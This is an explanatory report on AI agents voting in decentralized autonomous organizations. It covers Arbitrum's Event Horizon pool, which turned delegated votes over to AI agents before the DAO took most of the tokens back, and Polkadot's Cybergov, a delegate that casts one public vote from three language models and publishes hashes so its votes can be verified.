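# AI agents voting and deliberating in decentralized autonomous organizations

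## How DAOs vote and where an AI agent can act

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is an organization whose members control its rules and treasury by voting, with a blockchain recording the votes or carrying out the result. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single party can secretly alter it. DAOs run lending services, exchanges and grant funds, mostly within the cryptocurrency economy, and some hold large sums. Arbitrum DAO, which governs a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, had more than $1.3 billion under management in March 2025, according to *Arbitrum DAO* (2025), an overview by Entropy Advisors, a consultancy that works with the DAO.

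Members vote with governance tokens, which they can buy and sell. One token usually gives one vote, so members with more tokens have more say. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain, hold the DAO's money and enforce its rules.

Most token holders do not vote. Since about 2024, several DAOs have tried or planned to make up for low turnout with AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that read proposals and act on them. In Arbitrum, for instance, AI agents took over the voting power of seven million tokens that had been delegated to a project called Event Horizon. How much an agent can do, and how much harm a bad one can cause, depends on the steps a DAO takes to turn a suggestion into a payment.

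### From a forum post to a payment

In a DAO that follows Arbitrum's rules as of March 2025, a team of developers that wants $500,000 from the treasury to build a security tool would first post its proposal on the DAO's public forum. Discussion there lasts at least seven days, during which readers might question the budget and the team might revise its plan. The proposal then goes to an offchain vote on Snapshot, a website where token holders vote without paying a transaction fee. This vote measures support but moves no money. If it goes well, the team can adjust the text slightly and submit the proposal for a binding onchain vote through Tally, another governance website, where votes are blockchain transactions. Entropy Advisors estimated that the whole process takes around five weeks when nothing goes wrong, and often much longer.

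To pass, the proposal needs more than half of the votes in its favor and a quorum, the minimum voting power that must take part for the vote to count. Arbitrum set its quorum at 3 percent for spending proposals and 5 percent for changes to the governance rules or core software. It counted votes in favor and abstentions toward the quorum.

Suppose the quorum is 3 percent of 100 million tokens, or 3 million, and yes votes and abstentions both count toward it. One large delegate votes yes with 2.45 million tokens, and four hundred small holders add a combined 50,000. A fund votes no with 1 million, and another delegate abstains with 600,000. The proposal passes because yes wins by 2.5 million to 1 million, and the yes votes and abstentions total 3.1 million. It would still have passed without the small holders, with 3.05 million counted toward the quorum. But without the abstaining delegate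 it would have missed the quorum and failed, despite a majority of more than two to one.

The large delegate does not have to own those 2.45 million tokens. A holder with no time for proposals can delegate the votes to someone else and keep the tokens. The delegation lasts until the holder picks another delegate or transfers the tokens. In Compound, a lending service, and Uniswap, an exchange, tokens carry no vote until the holder delegates them, which can be to the holder's own address. *Understanding Blockchain Governance* (Messias, Pahari and colleagues, 2023), a study of both systems' blockchain records up to November 2022, notes that a wallet must delegate all of its tokens or none, although a holder can get around this by splitting tokens across several wallets. Among the DAOs that *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) covers, only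 the 0x Protocol lets one wallet divide its votes among several delegates.

Compound counts the voting power each address had in the block just before voting opened, so if a holder delegates to an AI agent and takes the delegation back mid-vote, the change affects only proposals that open for voting later.

After a Compound proposal passes, its code waits for at least two days in a timelock, a contract that delays execution so that people can inspect the code first. The formal procedure takes about a week, including about two days of discussion and three of voting before the timelock. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Systematizing DAO Governance* that such a delay helps only if somebody spots the fault and somebody has the power to stop the transaction. Compound missed such a fault in 2021, when its proposal 62 introduced a bug that let users claim more tokens than the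 rules allowed. Users wrongly received about $50 million worth of tokens before proposal 64 fixed the bug.

Some DAOs rely on people to carry out decisions after a vote. In Convex Finance, a yield service, any three of five appointed signers can execute the result of an offchain vote, and the signers may refuse a winning proposal they consider harmful.

### Who takes part

Turnout figures for DAOs vary widely, largely because researchers use different denominators. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) distinguishes the share of token holders who take part, the share of delegates, and the share of delegated voting power. The share of delegated voting power is typically the highest because voters with more voting power turn out more often.

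Turnout in Compound looks very different when measured against delegated tokens than against all tokens. Messias and colleagues found an average turnout of 33 percent of delegated tokens. But holders had delegated only about 2.7 million of the 10 million tokens in existence by the end of the study, so that turnout would be roughly 9 percent of the supply. This is consistent with *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (2022), which found that on average less than 10 percent of all Compound and Uniswap tokens were used to vote. It also cites a participation rate of about 70 percent among shareholders of US companies.

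Participation looks no higher in newer and broader data. In a snapshot of 54 DAOs taken on October 5, 2026, Madhwal and colleagues found that the median share of a DAO's total token supply voted on recent proposals was 4.3 percent. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, cites a study by Cong and colleagues that put average participation at 6.3 percent. Participation can be even lower when measured by the number of voters. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) reports that active voters had fallen to 1 or 2 percent of eligible voters in the latest votes that researchers had analyzed.

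Most of the votes cast come from a few large voters. In the study by Cong and colleagues, the top tenth of voters controlled 76.2 percent of the voting power. Messias and colleagues found that, on average, the 2.84 largest voters on a Compound proposal supplied half of all votes cast, and 3.25 were enough to reach the quorum and pass the proposal. For half of the executed proposals, two were enough. They did not publish the same count for Uniswap, but they found that ten accounts held 44.72 percent of its delegated tokens, compared with 57.86 percent in Compound.

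Madhwal and colleagues found the pattern to be general. In the median DAO, the largest delegate held about 42 percent of all delegated voting power and the ten largest held 98 percent. In 24 of the 38 DAOs for which they could calculate it, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone, though a proposal would still need a majority to pass. In 11 others, the quorum exceeded all delegated voting power, so no proposal could pass until more holders delegated theirs. The sample covers only DAOs that vote onchain through Tally, so it excludes those that vote only on Snapshot. It also excludes DAOs whose tokens the researchers could not match to a listing at a market-data provider.

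Delegation was supposed to ease the problem by letting busy holders lend their votes to attentive ones. In *What happens when anyone can be your representative?*, the political economist Andrew Hall reports on 18 Ethereum DAOs between 2021 and 2023, using data on more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals that he analyzed with Sho Miyazaki. Holders had delegated only about 17 percent of voting power to someone else. (The Compound figure above is higher partly because it includes holders who delegate to themselves.) Delegates voted on only 33 percent of proposals on average. The holders most likely to delegate were those who already voted often, so delegation mostly gave active members another option and brought in few inactive ones. However, Hall found that participation rose substantially when DAOs built websites where holders could compare and choose delegates, which suggests that the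 effort required is part of the reason holders don't participate.

### Why a small holder may sensibly stay away

Suppose a holder has 200 tokens worth $5 each, and a wasteful proposal would lower the token's price by 1 percent if it passed. She would lose $10. To vote against it, she would spend half an hour reading, which she values at $10, and pay a transaction fee. The median fee for a Compound vote in the data of Messias and colleagues was $1.48 (the mean was $7.88, and one voter paid $294). At the median fee, voting would cost her $11.48 in total. Even if she knew her vote would decide the outcome, she would spend more than the $10 she saved. Her chance of deciding it is tiny, and if it is one in ten thousand, her expected gain is a tenth of a cent.

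A fund with a million of the same tokens reads the same text and pays about the same fee, but it stands to lose $50,000. If it has a 10% chance of deciding the outcome, voting is worth $5,000 to it. So the fund votes and the small holder does not, and both decisions are reasonable.

An AI agent can make voting cheaper for a small holder, but it doesn't give her vote more weight. If the agent reads the proposal for two cents and votes offchain, where there is no fee, her cost drops from $11.48 to $0.02. That is still more than the tenth of a cent she can expect to gain by voting, so narrow self-interest would not move her, but a mild sense of duty now might. If ten thousand holders like her pool their votes, they stand to lose $100,000 between them, so a single delegate who reads the proposal once for all of them is clearly worth having, provided the delegate wants what they want.

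### What an agent may be allowed to do

"Using AI in governance" can mean anything from helping people read proposals to letting the AI govern. The table lists six levels of authority, from lowest to highest.

| Level | What the agent does | What the token holder still does |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize | Condenses proposals and forum debates | Weighs the matter and votes |
| Recommend | Suggests a vote, with reasons | Accepts or rejects the advice and votes |
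| Draft | Writes comments, or proposals and their code | Checks and submits the text, and votes |
| Vote subject to veto | Announces a vote and casts it unless the owner objects | Watches, and objects in time |
| Vote alone | Decides and casts the vote | Gives instructions beforehand; can end the arrangement afterwards |
| Appoint other decision makers | Passes votes on to others, picks committee members or creates further agents | At most, sets the terms of the whole system |

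Surveys classify agents on similar scales. Xia and colleagues sort them into assistive, semi-automatic and automatic. The scale in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) starts with agents that do read-only analysis, followed by agents that prepare transactions, agents that sign transactions themselves, and agents that work in groups.

The biggest step on the scale is from drafting to voting. Until then a person signs every vote, but an agent that votes needs a cryptographic key, and anyone who holds that key can sign with it. Algithami stresses that blockchain transactions can't be undone, even mistaken ones. Owners can limit the damage by delegating their votes to an address the agent controls and keeping the key to the wallet that holds the tokens. This prevents the agent from spending the tokens, though it can still vote badly.

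An owner's veto over an agent's vote is weaker where votes are final. Some voting systems, including MakerDAO's, let voters change their votes while voting is open, so an owner can correct an agent after it has voted. Compound's onchain contract does not, so an owner has to object before the agent votes, within a window of about three days. An owner who adopted an agent to avoid reading proposals is unlikely to catch its errors in that time.

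Agents also have influence at the lower levels. A summary that omits a proposal's main cost can change how a person votes, and a holder who approves every recommendation has in effect delegated their vote to the agent. Drafting is risky too, because a DAO proposal can include code that moves money. AgentDAO, a research system described by Xia and colleagues, translates plain-language requests into executable proposals, and a translation error could cause a faulty payment unless somebody checks the code.

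At the top of the scale, *QOC DAO* (2025) describes a three-step plan for a DAO without human voters. In the last step, the system identifies the groups that a proposal would affect and generates an AI agent for each. The agents score the proposal against a list of weighted criteria, and the DAO accepts the combined score as its decision. Somebody still has to choose the criteria and their weights, and whoever does would hold most of the power in such a DAO.

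### One agent for many holders, or one for each

Agents with the same authority can differ in whom they serve. An AI delegate votes with the tokens of many holders and takes a single position on each proposal, while a personal agent votes for one holder and tries to vote as that person would have.

A vote's result can depend on whether token holders share one AI delegate or each use a personal agent. Suppose a hundred holders own ten tokens each, sixty favor a proposal and forty oppose it, and an outside investor opposes it with 300 tokens. If all hundred have delegated to one AI that sides with their majority, it casts 1,000 votes in favor, including the opponents' 400, and the proposal passes by 1,000 to 300. If each has a personal agent that votes as the holder wishes, the agents cast 600 votes in favor and 400 against, and with the investor's 300 the proposal fails by 700 to 600.

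Human delegates do the same, and delegators put up with it because they can read a delegate's record and withdraw their delegation. An AI delegate is easy to inspect because it has one set of instructions and one voting history. But Xia and colleagues warn that a single capable agent could gather delegations from many users, concentrating voting power in organizations where a few delegates already hold most of the votes.

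In principle, personal agents avoid that kind of pooling. But they need detailed information about their owners, and holders who wanted to save time must supply it and keep it current. Having many agents also does not guarantee many independent judgments, because a thousand personal agents may all run on the same base model (the underlying general language model), and the same company may operate them.

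### Why researchers study agents in DAOs

DAOs make collective decisions unusually openly. Proposals and debates are public, and so is each onchain vote, with its size and the address that cast it. Madhwal and colleagues note that researchers can often reconstruct proposal histories, delegations and execution from public records. Researchers can then give an AI model an old proposal and compare its vote with what the voters decided. Hall values DAOs because people there delegate votes in earnest, over decisions with high stakes. Arbitrum DAO allocated over $700 million in its first two years. Where smart contracts carry out the outcome, a bad vote has consequences that it would not have in a laboratory exercise.

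The results may not carry over to public elections. Citizens have one vote each, while votes in a DAO depend on wealth. A DAO member can gain votes by buying or borrowing tokens, and some markets let holders rent out their votes without selling the tokens. Large voters may also have a direct commercial interest in the outcome. Messias and colleagues recount how Alameda Research, a trading firm that later collapsed, proposed and voted on Compound rules that would let users borrow against a token for which Alameda was one of the biggest issuers. DAO votes are also public, so late voters can see and copy early ones, which a secret ballot prevents. Finally, the records show addresses rather than people, and one person may control many addresses.

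About 60 percent of the Compound proposals that took effect adjusted technical parameters, a narrower kind of question than voters decide in most elections. Votes were also lopsided, with Compound proposals receiving 89 percent of votes in favor on average and a median of 99.99 percent. A program that always voted yes would have matched the outcome of 101 of the 133 proposals in Messias and colleagues' data, and most of the rest were canceled. High agreement between an AI voter and past results is therefore weak evidence of judgment unless the test includes enough contested votes.

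## Arbitrum: a seven-million-token delegation that passed to AI agents

In September 2024 Arbitrum DAO delegated 7 million ARB, its governance token, to a public voting pool so that people with few tokens could have a say. About six months later Event Horizon, the team that ran the pool, turned the voting over to AI agents without asking the DAO to vote on the change. In June 2025 the DAO took back all but 100,000 of the tokens.

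### A pool for small voters

The arrangement began with Event Horizon's *Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool* (2024). Event Horizon wanted to give small holders a reason to vote by lending them votes. Anyone could claim a free, non-transferable Voter Pass and use it to vote on Arbitrum's proposals inside the pool. Pass holders also had to meet the requirements of Gitcoin Passport, a service that looks for signs that a wallet belongs to a distinct person. The pool would then cast the votes of all 7 million tokens with the majority of those who had voted.

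Event Horizon called this implicit delegation because people who didn't vote in effect lent their share to those who did. The average share would be about 2,700 ARB with 2,600 voters and 437,500 ARB with 16. The larger share would be worth more than $200,000 at the price of roughly $0.50 per ARB that Event Horizon used. Low turnout was supposed to correct itself, since having fewer voters meant more voting power for each newcomer.

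The DAO kept the tokens in a wallet with five signers, one of them from Event Horizon, and any three could change the pool's vote to an abstention. The DAO could recall the delegation with an offchain vote, which is quicker than an onchain one. It also paid 325,000 ARB in grants, with 200,000 going to the team and 125,000 to the signers' stipends. Event Horizon expected the pool to rank about 15th among Arbitrum's delegates, too small to change the outcome of a typical proposal. During the forum debate on *Delegate to a public access, public good citizen enfranchisement pool*, one delegate asked that the signers also watch for sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many, and tell the DAO if it should revoke the delegation.

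Few people voted through the pool. In its mid-term report, Event Horizon gave an average of 10 to 15 voters per proposal over the first six months and called the result "not good". A critical delegate reviewed the pool's votes and counted an average of 16 voters, compared with an estimate of more than 2,600 made before the DAO approved the scheme. The delegate wrote in *Event Horizon Updates* that many of these voters were already Arbitrum delegates, so the pool had brought in even fewer new participants.

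Almost nobody took part, even though the pool let a person with no tokens steer hundreds of thousands of them. The critic concluded that ordinary users aren't interested in governance even when it gives them real influence. Event Horizon concluded that they were interested but were put off by the work of reading weeks of forum argument, joining calls, voting twice and explaining each vote.

### The switch to agents

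Event Horizon acted on its own interpretation and announced that each user would now have an AI "consul", an agent that votes on its owner's behalf until the owner tells it otherwise. Users could set one up in under two minutes by answering a few questions. According to the announcement, there were more than 120 agents in the first couple of weeks. The mid-term report, which came out shortly afterward, said the number of voters had grown from 10 to 150 in two weeks.

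The counts of 10 and 150 voters measure different things. Each of the 10 had opened a proposal and voted on it. An agent keeps voting even if its owner never checks on it, so somebody who spent two minutes on a questionnaire in March counts as a voter on every later proposal. The growth supports Event Horizon's view that effort was an obstacle, and it fits Hall's finding that participation rose when DAOs made delegates easier to compare, but it does not show that 140 more people were following Arbitrum's affairs. Even if all 150 are counted as participants, they were about 6 percent of the original estimate.

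At first, an agent received only its owner's preferences and the text of the proposal. Event Horizon then added the forum discussion so that agents would weigh objections to a proposal along with what the mid-term report called its "salesy" language. It stored forum posts in a database so the model could retrieve relevant passages. Agents wrote a rationale for each vote that the owner could read, and they could also draft forum comments or suggest changes to a proposal. Event Horizon did not post the comments automatically because it feared flooding the forum.

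In an early report, issued before a vote on lowering the quorum for constitutional proposals from 5 to 4.5 percent, Event Horizon said that 178 of 191 voters in the pool supported the change as it stood. The report condensed the agents' arguments into a debate between two invented speakers, Alice and Bob, and scored each side's conviction before and after the debate. Supporters' scores rose from 85 to 90 out of 100 and opponents' from 60 to 80, but the report did not explain how conviction was measured. The arguments were sensible. Bob, for example, warned that a DAO that lowers its quorum when turnout falls will find it easy to do so again.

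The 93 percent agreement could mean that the owners really did agree, or that agents built on similar models reach similar answers whatever their owners tell them. Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]*, a plan published later, gives reason to suspect the second. It lists the lack of differentiation between agents among the technology's greatest limitations. Changing an agent's prompt only subtly changed its reasoning, and the team thought the models would need further training for agents to differ in more meaningful ways.

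### How many agents cast one vote

When Arbitrum opened a proposal, Event Horizon made a copy of it for the pool. According to Event Horizon's documentation, each owner's personal agent cast one vote on the copy, and all 7 million of the pool's votes then went to the winning side on the real proposal. The pool therefore voted in Arbitrum as a single AI delegate.

Pooling the votes this way magnifies small majorities. Suppose 160 agents split 90 to 70 in favor of a proposal. Under the winner-take-all rule, the pool casts all 7 million votes in favor. If it divided them in proportion, it would cast about 3.94 million in favor and 3.06 million against, a net contribution of 875,000, or one-eighth as much. By the time of Event Horizon's *Roadmap*, the pool had more than 200 agents and still voted as one block. The *Roadmap* included proportional voting among its plans.

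Owners could preview their agent's vote and override it. This protects owners who check the votes, but part of the product's appeal was that owners would not need to review each vote.

The other safeguards were mostly a response to a sybil incident that came to light around the time of the switch, in which someone used several identities to influence a pool vote with about 30 participants. Event Horizon suspected a troublemaker from the delegates' chat channel, and it admitted that it had set the Gitcoin Passport requirement too low. It began blocking virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, and watching for many agents from one internet address. It also removed the voting button, so anyone who wanted to vote by hand had to tell an agent how to vote. This gave Event Horizon a written conversation for every voter, which it could search for suspicious similarities. It said it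 would freeze clusters of suspect agents and report its reasons to the DAO, and that their owners could appeal on the forum.

These measures made the pool harder to fool, but they also let its operator, Event Horizon, read every owner's instructions and stop any agent from voting. The company acknowledged this centralization and defended it by arguing that nobody had paid for these votes or had a right to them. Outsiders had few ways to check how it used this power. In its account of one vote that ended 79 to 17, Event Horizon described a handful of the opposing votes as "forced votes" made on "external instruction", without identifying who gave the instructions. Owners may have been overriding their agents.

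The signers' veto remained as a safeguard. By then a group called the MSS held both the tokens and the veto. Event Horizon extended the veto period to 22 hours after voting in the pool closed, and promised to alert the signers to close results and late surges of votes. It also proposed that the pool always abstain from contentious votes that it was likely to decide, which it said would leave "effectively zero risk" to the DAO.

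That goes too far, because an abstention counts toward Arbitrum's quorum and a vote against does not. Suppose a proposal needs 145 million votes for its quorum and has 140 million that count toward it, nearly all in favor, while the pool's agents oppose it. If the pool casts its 7 million tokens against, the proposal misses its quorum and fails. If the signers or the new rule turn that vote into an abstention, the count reaches 147 million and the proposal passes. A forced abstention would also take away the pool's say in the votes where 7 million tokens could matter, and the tokens were lent to small voters to give them that say.

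### What it takes to capture the pool

Event Horizon argued that growth was a defense, since every honest agent raises the number of fake ones an attacker needs. The pool is winner-take-all, so a bare majority of voters controls all 7 million tokens and no voter has a fixed share. The mid-term report listed about 43,000 ARB per voter, which implies roughly 160 participants. In a pool of 160, an attacker with 81 identities could control the whole delegation. The table shows how many ARB the attacker would gain per identity in pools of different sizes.

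| Participants | Identities needed for a majority | ARB steered per identity, with 7 million in the pool | ARB steered per identity, with 100,000 in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 875,000 | 12,500 |
| 160 | 81 | 86,420 | 1,235 |
| 1,000 | 501 | 13,972 | 200 |

At Event Horizon's price, buying 86,420 ARB on the market would cost around $43,000. A fake identity requires a wallet that can pass the identity check, an internet address that doesn't look suspicious and a short conversation with an agent. Going from 15 participants to 160 therefore made an attack ten times as laborious, but the effort was still small compared with what an attacker would gain. Cutting the delegation to 100,000 ARB leaves the number of identities needed at 81, but reduces the value of the votes an attacker would control from about $3.5 million to $50,000.

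An attacker usually needs fewer than a majority, because honest voters disagree. If 160 honest agents split 100 to 60, an attacker who adds 41 to the smaller side wins by 101 to 100. He needs 161 only if all 160 oppose him.

The arithmetic also depends on each agent representing one person, which some delegates doubted. In May or June 2025, the delegate organization SEEDGov pointed out that the pool had 187 active agents, though only 18 people had voted in it the previous December, and wondered who controlled the agents.

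### The DAO takes most of the tokens back

In May 2025, L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* formally challenged the delegation. L2BEAT, a research group that also votes as an Arbitrum delegate, had supported the delegation in 2024. By then the pool was the DAO's 19th-largest delegate, with almost all of its voting power coming from the treasury's tokens. L2BEAT offered three options: A would accept the switch to agents and leave the 7 million in place, B would accept the switch but reduce the delegation to 100,000 ARB, and C would end the program. None of the options would have affected the grants. The offchain vote was scheduled for May 29 to June 5, after a week of discussion.

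Critics most often argued that the DAO had lent its votes to bring more people into governance, and that Event Horizon should have asked for its consent before using them for something else. One delegate who voted for C warned that if a program with 7 million ARB could change its purpose without approval, others would do the same. Another complained that L2BEAT should not have had to hold Event Horizon to account.

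L2BEAT added that the original program had not delivered. Entropy Advisors looked at the data and agreed that participation was low and that the pool was vulnerable to sybil attacks. But it abstained because it wanted the DAO to wait a week, until the vote on lowering the constitutional quorum was over.

JoJo, a delegate, had raised this worry first. He estimated that taking 7 million reliable votes out of circulation would cancel at least a quarter of the relief expected from the lower quorum. Later figures support his estimate. Arbitrum's 3 percent quorum stood at 145.56 million ARB early the next year, according to Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] [Constitutional] DVP Quorum & Proposal Cancellation*, the pool's copy of a later proposal. Half a percentage point would then be about 24 million, and 7 million is 29 percent of that. JoJo said he would vote for A for this reason, although he disliked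 the idea of agents in governance. He later switched to B because he decided that the DAO should solve its quorum problem separately. His initial support for A shows how a DAO can come to depend on a voting bloc it has doubts about because the bloc votes reliably.

Most of those who explained a vote for B wanted the experiment to go on at a size where it could do no harm. GMX's governance committee had tried the agents and found them responsive and helpful. Several delegates thought 100,000 ARB too little and would have preferred 500,000 or a million, and at least two of them chose A because the ballot had no option in between. FranklinDAO wanted the tokens to go to delegates with a record of regular voting, with a cap of 500,000 each. (LobbyFi, a market for Arbitrum votes, planned to offer its own voting power on the question unless delegates objected.)

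Event Horizon backed the proposal and left the size of the cut to L2BEAT and the other delegates. Its pool also voted, with 189 votes for the reduction, 25 for leaving the delegation unchanged, 3 for ending it and 1 abstention. The result is consistent with the agents faithfully reporting what their owners wanted, but also with them following the forum, which they read and where their operator had already endorsed the cut.

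Option B won the DAO's vote. A closing update in the thread reported that more than 3 percent of the votable supply had taken part and that the MSS had started to return 6.9 million ARB to the treasury. The margin is unclear because the update gave no token totals for the three options, and the pool's 189 to 25 counts only the pool's own votes. Three-way ballots like this one can split the votes for change. Entropy has since sought to revive DAO procedures that deal with this problem. Under them, if the options to modify or cancel a program together reach the quorum, the DAO applies whichever option has the most votes.

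### Mandate drift and model error

One delegate gave "mandate drift" as the first reason for voting B. The term describes a program that changes into something its delegators did not approve, which is different from an error by a model.

If an owner tells her agent to oppose new spending, but it reads an enthusiastic forum thread and votes for a grant anyway, the model has made a mistake. She can correct it, and it affects only one of the 160 votes. But even if all 160 agents voted exactly as their owners would, Event Horizon would still be using 7 million tokens for a purpose that the DAO had not approved. Better models or owner overrides would not fix that. The DAO itself would have to approve the new program or recall the votes.

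Event Horizon denied that it had drifted. It said its mission had always been to increase the number of voters, and only the form had changed. It saw "no meaningful distinction" in who casts the vote as long as the vote reflects the user's will. This has some support in the 2024 text, which listed the number of voters and the participation rate as measures of success, without setting targets. But Event Horizon also promised in it the "collective cognition of hundreds" of pass holders and argued that talented people were staying away because they had no voice. Someone who answers a questionnaire once contributes a preference but very little thinking. The critics had the stronger argument, though the DAO had made the dispute possible by never defining what a voter was.

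The case provides little evidence about whether the agents voted well. The dispute was over authorization, turnout and identity, not any particular vote that an agent got wrong. Event Horizon asked whether readers would prefer 10 humans to 10,000 agents with 90 percent accuracy, but the 90 percent was hypothetical. It planned to check accuracy by asking owners after votes and by treating continued use as a sign of satisfaction, though this second check would also count owners who had forgotten about their agents as satisfied.

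The two kinds of failure also call for different safeguards. Previews, overrides and rationales help an owner catch a bad vote. The DAO could respond to mandate drift by recalling the delegation, which worked, but slowly. The agents could vote with the full 7 million tokens for roughly three months before the recall vote, and the process started only because another delegate wrote a proposal.

### Event Horizon after the vote, and the services that closed

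Event Horizon's next plan, the *Agentic Governance Initiative*, shifted the emphasis from voting to tools for human delegates. The team proposed to train models on the records of leading delegates so that authors could test proposals on simulated versions of them before publishing. It also proposed to build agents that would track whether funded projects met their goals. A representative of x23.ai, another company that built AI tools for DAOs, supported the work but objected to giving one provider a large block of votes. He preferred several competing agents, each with some voting power, whose performance the DAO could compare over time. Event Horizon replied that it was a product team and did not want to run a grants contest.

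The pool kept voting with agents after the cut. Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] AGV* (2025) records 385 votes from the pool in a council election at the turn of November and December 2025, more than at any point in the dispute. The leading candidate had 39.5 percent, so a winner-take-all rule would have given the entire block to someone most voters had not chosen. A week later the pool split almost evenly over a plan to pay delegates for voting. Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] Rewarding Active Delegates (RAD) Program* shows 187 votes against, 173 in favor and 11 abstentions. These divisions count against the simplest version of the worry about uniform agents, that they will all vote the same way.

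By spring 2026 voting in the pool had almost stopped. Its copy of the quorum proposal drew two votes between February 26 and March 11, both against. In early April it recorded none on Entropy's *[ARBITRUM] Transfer 6,000 ETH and Idle Stablecoins from the Treasury* (2026). These records don't show why voting declined. Event Horizon also had another line of business. Its *Incentivized delegation vaults (IDVs)* describes a "completely risk free" offer in which token holders earn rewards for delegating their votes while keeping their tokens. The holder's assets may well be safe, but a DAO still has to trust whoever receives the votes. Event Horizon proposed such a scheme to Uniswap to increase the number of tokens available for voting.

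*Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* (Shreves, 2026) gives a different account of the ending. In it, Shreves reports that the delegation ran out around September 2025 and that the community's decision not to renew it effectively ended the initiative. He concludes that grants with an end date hold their recipients to account. But the DAO had already withdrawn 98.6 percent of the tokens in June, three months before the year was up, in response to a delegate's challenge, and the pool was at its busiest in December. The remaining 100,000 ARB may have lapsed as he says, but an end date alone would have left the agents with 7 million votes all summer.

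Shreves also places Event Horizon and three other services in a wider collapse of AI governance tools. x23.ai, which summarized proposals and tracked delegates across 29 DAOs, closed on September 21, 2025. He quotes its commercial explanation, that it was moving toward products with "clearer, repeatable value and healthier unit economics". The other two were not primarily AI services. Polkassembly, a website for discussing and voting on proposals in the Polkadot network, went into archive mode after voters refused to fund its continued operation. Tally, the site through which Arbitrum ran its binding votes, announced in March 2026 that it was shutting down. According to The Defiant's *DAO governance platform Tally shuts down after six years*, it had served more than a million users over six years, and its chief executive, Dennison Bertram, blamed falling demand for DAO tools.

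So the closures are better evidence about the market for governance software than about AI. Shreves emphasizes that summaries and voting records are hard to charge for because they are useful only if everybody can read them, and that a DAO is a slow customer that may need a vote to sign or renew a contract. An AI delegate has the same difficulty, and its operator also has to pay for the models every time the agents read a proposal. If the users do not cover that cost, whoever does has an interest in how the agents vote.

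## Polkadot: three language models casting one public vote

Outsiders had few ways to check what Event Horizon's agents had read before a vote, or who had instructed them. Cybergov, an AI delegate on the Polkadot blockchain, was designed mainly to make such checks possible. It gave each proposal to three language models with different priorities, voted for or against only if at least two of them agreed, and published the material behind each vote. One developer built the first version in 10 to 15 hours.

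Anyone can ask Polkadot's treasury for money, and holders of its token, DOT, decide each request in a referendum by voting aye, nay or abstain. The Web3 Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Polkadot, lent voting power to selected delegates through its Decentralized Voices program. The program's fifth cohort ran from September 1, 2025 to January 15, 2026, according to the *Decentralized Voices* page on Subsquare, a Polkadot governance website. Cybergov joined the light track, which offered a smaller delegation. Subsquare lists 12 delegates and a delegation of 2 million DOT for this cohort but gives no separate figure for the light track.

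The call for applications, *Countdown to August 5*, advised candidates to promise to abstain on referendums that funded them or a competitor. In *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5*, Karim went further and proposed to take himself out of the decision. He called his convictions "irrelevant" and offered to run a program, publish what it did and accept no pay.

### From proposal to vote

Karim named his three models after the computers in the anime series *Evangelion*. In the application, Balthazar evaluates a proposal's effect on Polkadot's growth and market position. Caspar evaluates the treasury and developer activity, and Melchior evaluates security and decentralization.

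Suppose a team asks the treasury for 50,000 DOT to build a wallet. According to Karim's technical write-up of Cybergov, the system checks for new proposals every hour. When it finds the team's request, it downloads the text and onchain details from Subsquare and stores them as files. Another language model, with neutral instructions, answers some simple questions about the proposal, and the system produces a cleaned version of limited length.

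A computer owned by GitHub, a code-hosting company, then runs Cybergov's public code on the cleaned proposal. Each of the three models returns a vote and its reasons. If Balthazar and Caspar return aye and Melchior returns nay, Cybergov votes aye. If the models return one aye, one nay and one abstain, Cybergov abstains. It sends the vote to the blockchain and posts the three models' reasons as a comment under the proposal.

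The Foundation's delegation went to an account whose key Karim kept on a device with no network connection. Cybergov votes through separate proxy accounts that have only governance rights.

Karim wanted the system to wait two days before voting so that proposers could finish their text, but he launched it with the delay turned off. An experienced delegate replied that proposers rarely change a published text, and that an early AI vote would give people time to spot its mistakes. When Karim applied, somebody also asked whether he could override a vote if critical information came out later. Anyone can request a re-vote on a public page, but the models still decide it.

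### Where the system departed from the application

The working version was simpler than the one Karim had proposed.

| | Application | System at launch |
|---|---|---|
| What the models read | The proposal, its links and discussion, and background such as DOT's price, the treasury's balance and facts about the proposer | A cleaned version of the proposal's text and its onchain details |
| When information is missing | The system looks up more | The system abstains if the proposal relies heavily on outside links |
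| Where the evidence sits | IPFS, a file-sharing network that addresses each file by its content | Ordinary cloud storage |
| Which models vote | Open-source models, set to vary their answers as little as possible | Three replaceable models, with no repeat of the open-source commitment |

Caspar and Melchior also seem to have swapped roles. Melchior's published rationales discuss return on investment and developer activity, while Caspar's emphasize Polkadot's long-term survival.

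The loss of outside information matters most. Karim left out linked documents so that people could later verify what the models had read. Many old links no longer work, and a proposer can rewrite an online document after the vote. But a reader who welcomed the project pointed out that these documents often contain the budget, the detailed milestones and the team's earlier proposals. A careful human delegate would want all three before approving a payment.

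### What the published hashes prove

Cybergov's verification relies on hashes, which are short strings computed from files. Changing a single character of a file produces a different hash. Cybergov hashes the models' input and output files, lists these hashes and the exact code version in a manifest file, and then hashes the manifest. It submits the manifest's hash to the blockchain with the vote, and the GitHub run prints the same hash in a public log.

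To check a vote, a skeptic can download the manifest, hash it and compare the result with the hash on the blockchain. She can then do the same for each file the manifest lists. If Karim had rewritten a rationale after the vote, its hash would no longer match. The GitHub log lets her confirm that the manifest came from a run on GitHub's computers, not Karim's.

This is strong evidence of which files led to which vote. Karim admits that he could forge the inputs, but says he could not do so without being seen. That holds only if somebody compares the stored text with the proposal as it stood when Cybergov collected it, because a doctored proposal would still have a valid hash. Proposers can edit their text afterward, so a difference between the stored text and the current version might come from a later edit rather than forgery.

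Karim could also run the models repeatedly until he liked the answer. GitHub numbers its runs, so extra public runs would leave a trace, but he could test prompts privately on his own computer and start the public run once he found one that gave the vote he wanted. The public code would show the new prompt but not the ones he rejected. If the GitHub computer calls an outside service for its models, as the application planned, the log records the answers that came back but cannot prove which model wrote them.

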